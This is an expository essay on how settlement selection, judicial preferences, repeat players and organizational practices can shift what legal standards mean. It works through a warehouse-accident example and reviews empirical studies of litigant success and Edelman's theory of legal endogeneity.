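The operator has camera footage, maintenance records and a floor manager who saw the accident, while the claimant knows only that a vehicle hit her. Let *W* be the chance that an operator in a dispute like this one broke the standard. Courts make mistakes, so let *Q1* be the chance that an operator who broke the standard wins, and *Q2* the chance that an operator who met it loses.

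The claimant has to average over both possibilities. Her estimate of her chance of winning is

*Pp* = *W*(1 − *Q1*) + (1 − *W*)*Q2*

The operator does not need to average. If it met the standard, it puts her chance at *Q2*. If it broke the standard, it puts her chance at 1 − *Q1*. Subtracting the operator's estimate from hers gives the gap that matters for the trial condition:

- If the operator met the standard, the gap is *W*(1 − *Q1* − *Q2*).
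- If the operator broke it, the gap is −(1 − *W*)(1 − *Q1* − *Q2*).

Hylton assumes that courts are more accurate than coin flips, which makes 1 − *Q1* − *Q2* positive. The gap is therefore positive for careful operators and negative for careless ones. Suppose 60% of operators in these disputes broke the standard and courts get 10% of cases wrong in each direction.

| | Operator met the standard | Operator broke the standard |
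|---|---|---|
| Claimant's estimate of her chances | 58% | 58% |
| Operator's estimate of her chances | 10% | 90% |
| Gap | 48 points | −32 points |
| Result when a trial needs a gap above 40 | Trial | Settlement |

The careless operator knows it will probably lose, so it readily settles with a claimant who thinks the case is close to even. The careful operator won't pay what she asks, so it goes to trial. Claimants would win 58% of trials if every dispute were tried, but they win 10% here because only careful operators go to trial.

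Real estimates also contain random mistakes, which Hylton includes, so some claims against careless operators go to trial too. Suppose that, out of 100 claims, 45% of the 40 against careful operators and 10% of the 60 against careless ones reach trial. That produces 18 trials of careful operators and 6 of careless ones. Operators would win 70% of these 24 trials, but only 42% if all 100 claims went to trial.

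The standard shifts in operators' favor because three quarters of those opinions concern warehouses that did take reasonable precautions. Lawyers can soon cite a long list of things operators may do, such as painting walkways or putting mirrors at corners, and only a short list of things they may not. Hylton thinks something like this may have happened in medical malpractice. Courts approved so many specific practices that a doctor's duty of reasonable care largely became a duty to follow the profession's customs.

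Hylton is fairly unconcerned about this because he thinks the winners mostly deserve to win and give courts information that nobody else has. That is a good defense of the individual decisions, but a less convincing defense of the body of law they form, because courts learn very little about the practices that careless operators pay to keep out of court. A judge considering an unusual warehouse will find many precedents favoring the operator and few favoring the claimant.

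Claimants can also be the better informed side. Whether a product failed to perform as promised may depend on how it was used, which only the buyer knows. The same reasoning then favors buyers with good claims.

A claimant who understood the table would also take the operator's refusal to settle as bad news and lower her demand. Hylton deliberately leaves out this strategic reasoning, but the basic result does not seem to depend on the omission. Klerman and Lee describe newer models in which an uninformed plaintiff makes a single offer. In those models too, the defendants most likely to lose accept the offer and the others go to trial.

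Knowing the judge's prejudices is a different kind of advantage. Hylton finds that when one party can predict a judge's errors better than its opponent can, the law may temporarily come to reflect the judge's prejudices. He expects the effect to fade as the losing side learns to expect worse results, except when that side is a one-shotter, who may never get enough experience to learn. An injured worker would have to rely for that experience on a lawyer who appears often in the same court.

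The evidence for selection in general is much better than the evidence for any particular win rate. In a study that Klerman and Lee consider perhaps the best test, experts reviewed files from settled and tried malpractice claims. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% of claims that did not. Hylton's model implies this pattern, but unequal stakes could also help explain it, because doctors have reputations to protect. Klerman studied thirteenth-century English prosecutions from a period when judges had begun to demand jury verdicts even where the parties had already settled, and found that the verdicts in settled and unsettled cases were very different. One study of New York injury cases is an exception, because settlements closely matched what trials would have been worth on average.

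The 50% prediction has done less well. It holds strictly only as both sides come to predict outcomes almost perfectly, when nearly every case settles. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to that point because only about 1% of cases reached trial. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate nearer two thirds, since judges dispose of many other cases on motions. They also report weak support for the idea that unequal stakes shift results. In one study, plaintiffs won 3.8 percentage points less often where defendants had more at stake, a difference of borderline statistical significance. We should therefore say only that courts tend to try the close cases, and be suspicious of claims that an even win rate is the natural state of a legal system.

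### What judges see and what they want

Gillian Hadfield argued in 1992 that even judges who actively want efficient law may be unable to find it, because the cases before them are a biased sample. She attributed the bias not only to settlement but also to existing law, which changes what people do and therefore which disputes can arise.

If an early decision requires barriers, warehouses will install them. Few operators will then try vehicles that stop by themselves instead, and courts may never learn whether those would have been cheaper and just as safe. The bias could favor either side. If an early decision held that painted walkways are enough, courts would see few warehouses with barriers, and claimants would find it harder to show how well barriers work.

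Courts also depend on what the parties choose to present, and *The Quality of Law* (Hadfield 2006) models the consequences. Only the parties a rule directly affects know how it works in practice, and they will pay to inform a court only if the evidence costs less than what they have at stake. What the court learns then benefits later litigants. But some litigants spend money to mislead courts, which can make later decisions worse. A repeat player's spending could therefore improve a standard or make it worse, depending on the quality of the evidence it buys.

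Judges also have preferences. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, analyze this problem using the example of a dog that bites a man. They score how aggressive the dog is and how crowded the place is from 0 to 1, with every combination equally common. The owner should have used a leash, and ought to be liable, if the two scores add up to at least 1. The first judge hears only about the dog's aggressiveness and holds the owner liable if that score is above 0.5. This rule gives the wrong answer in a quarter of cases, and half of those errors hurt owners while the other half hurt victims.

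A later judge has to respect that precedent but can distinguish it by adding a new consideration, in this case how crowded the place is. An even-handed judge would excuse the owner of a gentle dog except in quite crowded places, and the owner of a fierce dog only in fairly empty ones. Errors then fall to one case in eight. A judge who strongly favors owners would excuse every owner of a gentle dog, and would hold the owner of a fierce dog liable only where the crowding score is above 0.5. That rule leaves the error rate at one case in four, but every error now excuses an owner who should have been liable.

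Gennaioli and Shleifer nevertheless conclude that change through distinguishing improves the law on average, if it takes judges little effort. Judges' opposite biases cancel out, and the information that distinguishing adds remains. But Gennaioli and Shleifer assume equal numbers of judges on each side and leave out the selection of disputes. If most judges sympathize with one side, or one side can steer cases to sympathetic judges, there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel. Overruling a precedent, unlike distinguishing it, adds no information, and Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) find that judges overrule more often the further a precedent lies from their own views.

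A judge may also favor the party with more resources without being biased toward it. In the model in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert 2019), the losing side decides whether to appeal, and an unbiased trial judge who dislikes being reversed enough will systematically favor the richer party.

Miceli combines selection with judicial preferences. Adapted to the warehouse, his model has some jurisdictions that require barriers and others that don't. Only a trial can change the law, so the reading that produces more trials gives judges more chances to replace it. Let *B* be the trial rate where the law requires barriers, *N* the trial rate where it does not, and *d* the share of judges who favor operators. In the long run, the share of jurisdictions that require barriers settles at

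(1 − *d*)*N* / [(1 − *d*)*N* + *dB*]

If judges divide evenly and trials are three times as common where there is no barrier requirement, 75% of jurisdictions end up requiring barriers. If three quarters of the judges favor operators, the share drops to 50%. The strength of precedent is not in the formula. It affects how quickly the law changes, but it doesn't affect the final share of jurisdictions requiring barriers unless it changes how often people go to trial. The effect on speed still has some value, and Miceli (2009), in *Legal Change*, argues that binding precedent is desirable because it restrains biased judges.

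Miceli's litigants are one-time players, so none of them tries to manipulate the trial rates. But a repeat player can protect a favorable reading of the standard by settling the cases that might overturn it. If the operators lowered the trial rate in the jurisdictions whose law they liked to the level elsewhere by settling more cases there, the share of jurisdictions requiring barriers would fall from 75% to 50%, even though the judges would still be evenly divided.

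### How fast a standard might drift

We can estimate how far a repeat player might move a standard from its win rate and an assumption about precedent. Suppose that each decision raises the winning side's chances in later cases by one percentage point, and that the operator wins 70% of trials. On average, each trial moves the standard 0.4 points toward the operator (0.7 points toward it minus 0.3 points back). After 50 trials, the operator's chances on the same facts would be 20 points higher. If it won 50% of trials, the expected drift would be zero.

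Nobody has measured these quantities for a warehouse statute, and the one-point figure is invented. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter.

| Assumption | Expected drift toward the operator after 50 trials |
|---|---|
| The operator wins 70%, and each decision moves the standard one point | 20 points |
| The operator wins 50% | 0 |
| The win rate falls steadily from 70% to 50% | 10 points |
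| Only one decision in ten says anything new about the law | 2 points |
| Each decision matters 2% less than the one before | 13 points |
| Each loss moves the standard three points instead of one | 10 points toward claimants |

Operators' win rate may fall because people respond to the law. As courts become friendlier to operators, claimants with borderline cases lower their demands and settle, or never sue. The cases that still reach trial should then be close ones under the new reading, and if stakes are equal, the win rate should move back toward 50%. The standard would then stop drifting, but it would not return to where it started. The private information Hylton describes lasts longer, because knowing that operators usually win does not tell a claimant what happened in her own accident.

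The standard drifts faster if each win also makes the next trial easier to win. If the operator starts with a 70% chance of winning, that chance would on average reach 100% after about 47 trials. We would expect lawyers to stop taking the cases long before then.

The assumption about how many decisions add a new interpretation of the standard probably deserves the most attention, because most disputes are about facts rather than law. Even decisions that interpret the standard may matter less as they accumulate, since a court writing the fortieth opinion on barriers has fewer open questions to settle than the court that wrote the first.

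An operator that wins 70% of trials would gain nothing on average if each loss moved the standard two and a third times as far as each win. One decision by the highest court could undo all 20 points, regardless of the earlier average.

Chance also matters over short periods. Even if the operator wins exactly half its trials in the long run, there is about a one-in-three chance that the standard will be more than seven points from where it started after 50 trials. Someone who looked only at those trials might see drift and look for someone to blame.

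### What to find out first

To choose among the models, we need to know who has a continuing stake in the standard, and it may not be the named parties. An insurer may control the operator's defense and have an interest in every warehouse it covers, while a union, an advocacy group or a specialized law firm may support the claimant. For each of them, it helps to know how many similar disputes they expect, whether they can afford an appeal, and whether they can turn down a good settlement. An advocacy group often cannot turn one down, because the client decides whether to settle.

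We also need to know who has private information when the parties bargain. Much of the operator's advantage disappears if the claimant's lawyer sees the camera footage before negotiations begin, but if the operator hands it over only shortly before trial, most cases will have settled before the claimant's lawyer sees it. Knowledge of the particular judge or court also matters.

It then matters whether both sides have these advantages or only one does. The table assumes judges with no strong or one-sided preferences.

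| Who has a continuing stake | Who has private information | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | Neither side | No steady direction, with close cases decided both ways |
| Neither side | The operator | A tilt toward operators, mostly through decisions that approve careful conduct |
| The operator | Neither side | Drift toward operators, whether or not their reading is the cheaper one overall |
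| The operator | The operator | The strongest drift toward operators |
| Both sides, with similar funding | Neither side | Movement toward the reading that costs the two sides least in total |
| Both sides, with similar funding | Each side has some | No clear prediction, so judges' own views matter more |

The fourth row is probably the most common position for a large company facing individual claimants, but researchers have not studied it enough. Klerman and Lee knew of no work on how unequal stakes affect win rates in models where one side is better informed. Hylton extended his own model to unequal stakes and found that careful defendants still go to trial more often than careless ones. He thinks this limits how far an interest group can push the law toward an inefficient rule. But when the better informed side also has the continuing stake, its information and its stake push the standard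 in the same direction. Hylton's finding then means only that the operator's victories will tend to come from cases about its better-run warehouses.

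## How to read the evidence that better-resourced parties win

Most evidence that better-resourced parties do well in court comes from studies in which researchers take a large sample of decisions, judge which side probably had more money and experience, and count how often that side won. These counts are a reasonable test of whether better-resourced parties win more of their cases, but not of whether those parties change what a legal standard means.

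### Who wins on appeal

Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues sampled 5,904 decisions by 16 US state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970 for *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (1987). Court opinions rarely mention how rich the parties are, so the researchers sorted parties into classes and assumed, for example, that a company is stronger than an individual and a state government is stronger than a company.

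They also had to adjust for how often appeals courts uphold the earlier decision. The side that appealed lost about 60% of the time, so a party that seldom appeals will look successful. They therefore calculated each party's net advantage, which is the share of its own appeals that it wins minus the share of its opponents' appeals that succeed. Business organizations won 39.1% of their appeals against individuals, and individuals won 37.3% of theirs, so the businesses had a net advantage of 1.8 percentage points. The businesses still lost slightly more than half of these cases because they brought more of the appeals.

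When the two sides belonged to different classes, the stronger side won 42.0% of its appeals and the weaker side won 36.8%, a net advantage of 5.2 points. If both sides appealed equally often, the stronger side would win only 52.6% of the cases. The gap was wider where it was clearer which side was stronger. Creditors had an advantage of about 9 points over debtors, and landlords had one of 19 points over tenants, though from fewer than 100 appeals. In private disputes generally, the gap shrank from 6.3 points in 1870–1900 to 1.8 in 1940–70.

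The gaps are much larger in the federal courts of appeals, mainly because the federal government wins so often. Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan first reported this in 1992, using a single year of decisions. Songer, Sheehan and Haire's *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (1999) extended the count to 64 years and collected the results of earlier studies.

| Court and period | Decisions counted | Net advantage in percentage points |
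|---|---|---|
| 16 US state supreme courts, 1870–1970 | 5,904, from every fifth year | City and state governments +11.8, business organizations +3.1, individuals −1.5 |
| US courts of appeals, 1986 | Published and unpublished, from three of 12 circuits | Federal government +45.1, businesses +1.6, individuals −18.2 |
| US courts of appeals, 1925–1988 | A random sample of published decisions from every circuit | Federal government +25.6, businesses −2.8, individuals −12.6 |
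| US Supreme Court, 1953–1988 | 36 years of decisions, with ten categories of party | Federal government +35.9, big business −19.3, individuals −17.4 |

These scores include cases between two parties of the same kind. In the 64-year study, when businesses and individuals faced each other, businesses had a net advantage of only 6.3 points, while the federal government had 34.5 over individuals. The business advantage also varied widely over time. Businesses were ahead by 33.6 points in 1937–45, individuals by 6.4 in the 1960s, and businesses again by 8.0 in 1970–88. Companies can hardly have lost and regained their litigation experience that quickly, so the judges, the law or the mix of cases must have changed.

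The US Supreme Court's changing ideology seems to affect who wins more than differences in the parties' resources and experience do. Sheehan, Mishler and Songer reached this conclusion in *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties* (1992) after comparing ten categories of party. Poor individuals had the lowest overall success rate, but even they had a net advantage over state governments, and they did substantially better when the Court was liberal.

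The most recent count, *The Supreme Court's Pro-Wealthy Bias Is Growing* (2026), comes from the advocacy group Roosevelt Forward. Research assistants read opinions from 69 years of Supreme Court cases and identified 1,782 that directly moved resources between rich and poor. Over time, the justices' votes in these cases split along party lines in many types of dispute. The coding records who benefits from a decision, regardless of which side had the better lawyers, so the result is better evidence about judges' politics than about litigants' skill.

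State courts also differ from one another. Brace and Hall, in *"Haves" Versus "Have Nots" in State Supreme Courts*, examined all 6,750 cases that state supreme courts decided in 1996. They found that a court's surroundings strongly affected how much of its time it spent on disputes between unequal parties and who won them.

Results from other countries are mixed. Corporations had a 14-point advantage over individuals in the English Court of Appeal, according to the review by Songer and colleagues. But individuals did better than either businesses or governments in the Philippine Supreme Court. Stacia Haynie, who studied the Philippine cases, suggested that courts in developing societies may favor redistribution because it makes the public see them as more legitimate.

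*A Classic at 25* (Lempert 1999) describes a study in which Yoav Dotan compared how richer and poorer petitioners fared against public bodies in Israel's High Court. The richer petitioners did only slightly better, and the difference disappeared when the poorer ones had lawyers. The study doesn't test what happens when richer and poorer parties face each other in court.

### How much the lawyer adds

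Dotan's result suggests that some of a party's apparent advantage comes from its lawyer. The political scientist Kevin McGuire argued in 1995 that experienced advocates win more often in the US Supreme Court whoever their clients are. But the parties that can hire such advocates may also be the ones the justices already favor. To isolate the effect of argument, we would have to hold constant both the kind of party and the judges' preferences.

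Songer, Bowie and a co-author combined data on cases in the federal courts of appeals with interviews of more than 60 judges. They found that repeat players hire better lawyers, and that those lawyers add to their clients' success even after allowing for ideology.

Other studies suggest that the benefit of better lawyers has limits. According to *Attorney Expertise, Litigant Success, and Judicial Decisionmaking*, which also covers the federal courts of appeals, judges sided with plaintiffs more often when the defendant's lawyer did not specialize in the relevant law. The finding points to a minimum level of expertise below which lawyers do badly, either because they don't know the law or because they choose poor cases to appeal. In *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, Samaha and Heise found that large firms and large teams do not seem to do better on appeal, other things equal, though they found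 suggestive evidence that an experienced lead lawyer helps the side defending the original decision. So a client who already has a competent specialist may gain little by paying for a larger team.

Wheeler and colleagues used a cruder measure, whether each side's lawyer worked alone or in a firm. Appellants represented by a firm won 41.7% of the time against a lawyer working alone, and appellants whose lawyer worked alone won 34.7% of the time against a firm. Nearly all of the benefit of having the apparently better lawyer went to weaker parties. Weaker appellants won 30.9% of their appeals with the apparently worse lawyer and 43.9% with the better one, while stronger appellants won 39.0% and 40.5%.

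Even so, differences in lawyers account for little of the stronger parties' overall advantage in those courts. In 503 private cases, the stronger party had a firm and the weaker party had a lone lawyer, but the reverse was true in 368. The difference is about 6% of the private cases compared, so a seven-point benefit in those cases adds less than half a point to the average. When both sides had firms, the stronger party still had a net advantage of 5.4 points.

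A party's law firm is a poor proxy for the quality of its argument. In a 1978 study that Wheeler and colleagues summarize, Marvell rated the briefs and oral arguments himself in 109 appeals to one state's supreme court. He rated the two sides about equal in nearly 40% of the cases. In the rest, the side he rated higher won almost three quarters of the time, and it almost always won the few cases where the difference was very large.

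The three-quarters figure probably overstates the effect of skill, because it is easier to write a good brief for a good case. Good lawyers may also turn down bad cases, which would inflate their records in all of these studies. The cleanest test would be to assign lawyers to clients at random.

The studies also don't show what would happen if one side's lawyer were far better than any in the sample. If a lawyer only needs a minimum level of expertise, extra skill would add little against a competent opponent. Marvell's few lopsided cases suggest instead that the size of the gap between opposing lawyers matters, in which case extra skill could add a lot. Large gaps were rare in the courts he reviewed, and judges in the same study seldom described a substantial imbalance, so there is little evidence to decide between these two possibilities.

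### Lempert's objection

Richard Lempert, a law professor at the University of Michigan, reviewed this research 25 years after Galanter's essay. He concluded that nobody had shown that repeat play matters to success in litigation, and that it still wasn't clear whether the "haves" come out ahead there.

Lempert questions whether repeat play itself causes parties to win, because parties that litigate often are usually also rich and powerful. Governments also benefit from a special moral status and help choose the judges. To isolate the effect of repeat play, we would need to compare powerful parties that litigate often with equally powerful parties that don't. Lempert found only one study that came close, by Kathryn Hendley and colleagues on Russian businesses, and it showed no consistent effect. That study also measured how the businesses handled disagreements, not whether they won lawsuits.

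Experience of court doesn't help weak parties. Defendants with criminal records receive heavier sentences than first-time defendants, and at trial the prosecutor may use the record to discredit their testimony. Lempert therefore thought that repeat play mostly helps people who already have power. Galanter had allowed for this by including resources in his definition of a repeat player, but this makes the theory harder to test, because any advantage such a party has might come from its resources alone.

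The counts also rest on a guess about who is a repeat player. Songer and colleagues checked their guess by looking up parties' earlier appearances in the federal courts of appeals. As the theory assumes, none of the individuals in a sample of 30 cases had appeared there in the previous five years, but only 24 of 50 businesses had. A company may also be in court constantly over unpaid invoices and have no experience of the issue in the case a researcher samples.

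Government victories account for the largest gaps, and a simpler explanation for them than playing for rules is that government lawyers drop weak appeals. They have more possible appeals than time, they earn the same salary whether or not they appeal, and a record of losing may hurt their careers. A private lawyer who gets paid win or lose has less reason to talk a client out of a hopeless appeal. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (Farole 1999) retested the findings of Wheeler and colleagues with more recent data. Lempert reports that governments, but not necessarily all repeat players, came out ahead in the five courts Farole studied.

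Lempert also questioned what it means to come out ahead. Because parties settle selectively, nobody can tell from published decisions which side does better overall. A judgment may also be worth less than it looks. When Neil Vidmar counted a small claims case as a victory for a business only if the business secured at least half the money it had asked for, businesses no longer came out ahead of individuals.

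We would also need to know who ought to have won. If a lender brings 100 claims, 95 of them valid, and wins 90, the courts have treated it slightly worse than it deserved. Lempert called this missing information the "justice baseline." In injury cases nobody knows how much defendants should be paying, so a tally of verdicts can't show whether they pay too little.

Not everyone who wins a case gains from it. In *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer (1999) point out that the winner might have achieved the same result without an expensive lawsuit, while the loser may still get some of what it wanted. For example, car dealers gained new safeguards from manufacturers after losing in court.

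Lempert did not think that courts treat everyone equally. He guessed that the "haves" do fare better, but that repeat play is not the main reason, and that they have changed the law in their favor more through legislatures than through litigation. He also expected the "have nots" to do relatively better against the "haves" in court than in other places where their interests conflict. A drafter who takes that last point seriously should be slow to move a dispute out of the courts just because they seem to favor the "haves."

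Later research by Songer and Bowie identified better lawyers as one reason that repeat players win, which the earlier counts could not show. But a rich one-shotter can hire the same lawyers, so this finding fits Lempert's emphasis on wealth at least as well as Galanter's emphasis on repetition.

Data on insurance claims is better evidence that repetition itself helps. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom and Engstrom, 2023) describes Colossus, a program that large American car insurers use to value injury claims. Insurers reportedly settle these claims for about 20% less than they did before adopting it. They also hold confidential records of past settlements, which even a rich party can accumulate only by handling many claims. This advantage in settlements doesn't show that insurers have changed the law, and none of these later studies makes the comparison between equally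 powerful parties that Lempert asked for.

### Why plaintiffs started losing

In 1985 plaintiffs won 70% of the civil cases that went to judgment in US federal courts, but in recent decades they have won about 40% or less. Engstrom and Engstrom take these figures from a 2019 article by Alexandra Lahav and Peter Siegelman, and present them as a sign that the system may be tilting further toward the "haves." The drop does not by itself prove such a drift.

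Plaintiffs' win rates are harder to interpret because repeat players are often the plaintiffs. In American state courts, debt collection grew from roughly one in nine civil cases in 1993 to one in four in 2013, so a rising win rate for plaintiffs there could mean that repeat players were doing better.

A change in the mix of cases could also produce the whole fall. Suppose plaintiffs always win 80% of contract cases and 20% of prisoners' rights cases. If five sixths of the judgments are in contract cases, plaintiffs win 70% overall. If the share of contract cases falls to a third, plaintiffs win 40%, even though their chances in each kind of case haven't changed. These numbers are invented, but Engstrom and Engstrom list prisoners' suits as one of the explanations. The table adds tests that could distinguish between the explanations.

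| Possible explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Courts decide more cases of the kinds that plaintiffs usually lose | The fall mostly disappears when we compare cases of the same type |
| Judges end more cases before trial | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial holds up, while more cases end on defendants' motions |
| Presidents have appointed less sympathetic judges | Judges in the same court who receive similar cases differ according to who appointed them |
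| Judges manage trials more actively | Plaintiffs do worse before judges who set time limits or split trials into stages |
| Jurors have become more suspicious of claims | Plaintiffs lose more jury trials, but do as well as before when a judge decides alone |
| Congress or the Supreme Court has changed the law | The win rate drops soon after each change, and only in the fields it affects |
| Defendants settle strong claims and fight weak ones | Settled claims become stronger compared with tried ones, especially against defendants that expect many more claims |

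Several of these explanations could be true together, but timing helps rule some out. Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009 made it easier to dismiss weakly supported complaints, but they can't explain any earlier fall.

The decline of trials probably deserves particular attention because it changes what a win rate measures. In 1975, trials ended more than twice as many federal cases as summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the important facts are not in real dispute. Summary judgment may now be about six times as common as trial. A defendant who wins a motion for summary judgment wins the case, but a plaintiff who defeats one usually only gets to continue, and often settles, so the success is never recorded as a judgment for the plaintiff. Plaintiffs' recorded win rate could therefore fall a long way even if every plaintiff received the same amount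 of money as before.

Engstrom and Engstrom are most worried about the last explanation in the table. They argue that large companies can now predict the value of routine claims well enough to settle early the ones they are likely to lose and take the ones they are likely to win to judgment, which they call the "litigation of losers." Their description of the software makes this plausible, but estimating how much of the fall this practice explains would require the settlement files, which the companies keep confidential.

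These explanations also imply different things about what a standard means. A change in the mix of cases need not affect its meaning at all. If defendants settle the strong claims, the meaning may drift later. If the Supreme Court has already rewritten the law, the meaning has changed, but a plaintiff's lawyer would learn more about the change from the Court's opinions than from the win rate.

### Why winning cases is not the same as moving doctrine

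The researchers who counted outcomes in large numbers of appeals deliberately ignored doctrine, the legal principles that courts state and apply. Wheeler and colleagues counted a party as losing even when it had persuaded the court to rule narrowly and avoid a major change in the law. They said they were not trying to assess whether the courts' policies favored the "haves."

Suppose our warehouse operator wins nine out of ten appeals because the claimants missed deadlines or lacked evidence. In the tenth, the court holds that "reasonable precautions" always include barriers. The operator has won most of its appeals, but the law is now much less favorable to it. Lempert raised the possibility that, in appeals generally, the "haves" could win often without setting important precedents, while the few cases they lost moved the law against them.

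Even if every victory moved the standard a little, many of the measured advantages would move it slowly. In the earlier calculation, each decision moved the standard one point, so an operator that won 70% of its trials moved it 20 points in 50 trials. With equal numbers of appeals, the stronger parties in the state supreme courts would have won 52.6%, which would move the standard 2.6 points over 50 decisions. The federal government's advantage over individuals would move it about 17 points. So the counts give some reason to worry about standards applied in cases between the federal government and individuals, and less reason to worry about ordinary private disputes in state courts.

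Albiston's study of family leave cases gets closer to doctrine because it examines which decisions judges publish. Lempert thought she had found a real mechanism in summary judgment and the appeals that follow it, but he listed several things her data could not show. The employers may not have been repeat players in leave cases at all, and their lawyers may have filed the motions routinely. Presidents Reagan and Bush had appointed many of the judges, and more liberal judges might have turned the same motions into precedents for employees. Most importantly, nobody had shown that a claim that succeeded when the law was new would fail later. Testing that would require following the law itself over time.

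Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, did track the law itself, though a different kind of law. They read all 461 decisions they could find in which American state appeals courts applied the economic loss rule to construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. The rule prevents people from suing in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, when their loss is purely financial. If a builder installs windows carelessly and they let in rain, the owner can sue in tort over furniture the water ruins, but has to rely on the contract to recover the cost of reinstalling the windows.

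Niblett and colleagues recorded what each court said the law was and which exception it applied, if any, rather than inferring the law from who won. The selection of disputes therefore could not bias their findings in the way it biases counts of victories, but it could still have influenced which legal questions came before the courts.

They separated exceptions that most states accept, such as the one for fraud, from what they called idiosyncratic exceptions, which courts elsewhere had rejected in similar cases. Colorado, for example, let property owners sue builders for carelessness where Utah did not. Courts applied the widely accepted exceptions in 114 of the 461 cases and idiosyncratic ones in 57.

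If the law were settling, the idiosyncratic exceptions should have become rarer. They did until the mid-1990s, but then they became more common again. Niblett and colleagues remark that if they had written ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the states were converging on a single rule. Instead, they found no convergence on any version of it. Short records can therefore mislead, since 25 years of steady movement did not last.

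Their results offer little support for the idea that stronger parties steadily shift the law in their own favor. The usual defendants were builders, architects and manufacturers, whom the rule protects, so a decline in exceptions helps them. The first two decades therefore look like drift in their favor. The last decade looks like the reverse, and no change in the economics of construction explains it.

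Niblett and colleagues also compared cases by the parties' economic strength. They counted individual owners, residents' associations and small builders as weak, and developers, manufacturers, architects and others as strong. Courts applied idiosyncratic exceptions in 17.6% of cases where a weak plaintiff sued a strong defendant, but in only 7.4% of cases where both sides were strong. This suggests that judges sometimes make exceptions out of sympathy for the weaker party, which would work against drift.

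The evidence for sympathy is mild, though. The rate was also 17.6% when a strong plaintiff sued a weak defendant, where sympathy for the weaker party should have had the opposite effect. There were only 34 such cases, so 17.6% is about six decisions. The parties' relative strength made no significant difference to how often courts applied exceptions of all kinds. The study is also not a direct test of repeat play, because strength here means economic power, and a large developer may have very little experience with this issue.

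The courts' own experience did seem to matter, since judges were more likely to apply an idiosyncratic exception in the first ten cases a state heard than in later ones. But the busiest states still differed. New York's courts applied some exception in 16% of cases and California's in 53%, and exceptions were becoming more common in New York and less common in California. Niblett and colleagues found that neither judges' political ideology nor the way each state selects its judges explained the differences between states.

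None of the studies discussed here compares a standard with a rule. Niblett and colleagues examined one rule and its exceptions, and the counts of appeals mix rules and standards. A fair comparison would need a rule and a standard that govern similar disputes in the same courts, with the same kinds of party on each side. Researchers would then have to read the opinions, as Niblett and colleagues did, and record whether courts treated the same facts differently over time. The study would need to cover several decades of decisions, because a study of the economic loss rule that ended in 1995 would have reached the wrong conclusion.

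## How to check whether a party's own practices are becoming the standard

A standard can come to mean what one side wants even if that side never wins an important case. For example, judges may accept the warehouse operators' safety manual as "reasonable precautions" simply because every operator has one.

This is legal endogeneity, a theory that the sociologist and law professor Lauren Edelman developed by studying American employers. She borrowed the term from statistics, where an explanatory variable is endogenous if the outcome it is supposed to explain also affects it. In her account, organizations affect the law that governs them, though people usually picture law as acting on organizations from outside.

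### How a procedure becomes proof

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. Seron (2018) explains in a review of Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) that the Act neither defined discrimination nor specified what evidence would prove it. An employer that wanted to comply, or appear to, had to guess what courts would want.

Employers responded with measures that outsiders could see, such as written policies, equal opportunity offices, training and grievance procedures. Government bodies adopted them first, then contractors and universities, then other private employers. Some of these measures changed how managers hired and promoted people, but others changed little, because a company could open an equal opportunity office without giving it authority over managers.

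Personnel managers, lawyers, consultants and insurers then spread the same measures from one employer to the next. They had their own reasons for describing the law as hostile, vague and constantly changing. The sociologist Frank Dobbin writes in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* that personnel managers and diversity experts exaggerated the legal risk to get companies to buy compliance measures. Once most large employers had a grievance procedure, it counted as best practice, and an employer without one looked careless.

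When employees sued, employers' lawyers pointed to the procedures. *Working Law* divides the judges' response into three steps. Judges first refer to a procedure in their opinions. Later they treat it as relevant to whether the employer broke the law. Eventually they defer to it, accepting its presence as evidence of compliance without asking whether it works.

Judges can do this without favoring employers. A discrimination case often depends on why a manager made a decision, which nobody can observe directly. An orderly procedure suggests a rational employer, and courts have tended to assume that rational employers don't discriminate. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) points out that most federal judges have led organizations or represented large ones, so these procedures look familiar to them.

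A party's practices can become the standard without anyone setting out to shape the law. A small company that has never been sued can buy its grievance procedure from a consultant and benefit if judges come to view such procedures favorably. The procedures also stop some disputes from reaching court. A manager who hears an internal complaint may treat discrimination as a personality conflict, and a lawyer may advise an employee that she is unlikely to beat an employer with a well-run complaints process. In experiments that Seron describes, people rated a company as fair after seeing its diversity statement, even though they had also seen data showing that it failed to promote women and minorities.

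An employer that loses a case can still help other employers. If the judge explains what was wrong with its procedure, they learn what procedure to adopt.

### What judges wrote in 1,024 opinions

In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They took every fiftieth case from a search of Westlaw, a database that includes many decisions courts never formally published. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion and recorded how the judge treated 45 kinds of policy, office and practice. The students recorded deference when a judge used one of these as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without really examining whether it was adequate.

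Deference took three forms. In some opinions the judge never considered whether the employer's procedure was adequate. One appeals court held a hospital worker's failure to use the grievance procedure against him, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. In other opinions the judge called a procedure adequate while describing facts that suggested otherwise. In a 1988 case, an employer had changed its system for rating employees and had ranked the plaintiff too low on one criterion, but the court dismissed both facts as irrelevant. In the remaining opinions the judge recognized that the procedure was defective and relied on it anyway.

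An opinion stayed out of these categories if it showed even brief scrutiny. For example, a power company defended its refusal to promote a woman by citing its policy against employing relatives. She won after the court checked how the company had applied the policy. The company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and promoting her would not have broken it anyway.

Deference became more common over time. In the trial courts, it appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, Edelman and colleagues found none before 1980, but almost 30% of opinions showed it by the mid-1990s. They found it most often where plaintiffs lacked clout and where the judge had to rule on something unobservable, such as intent.

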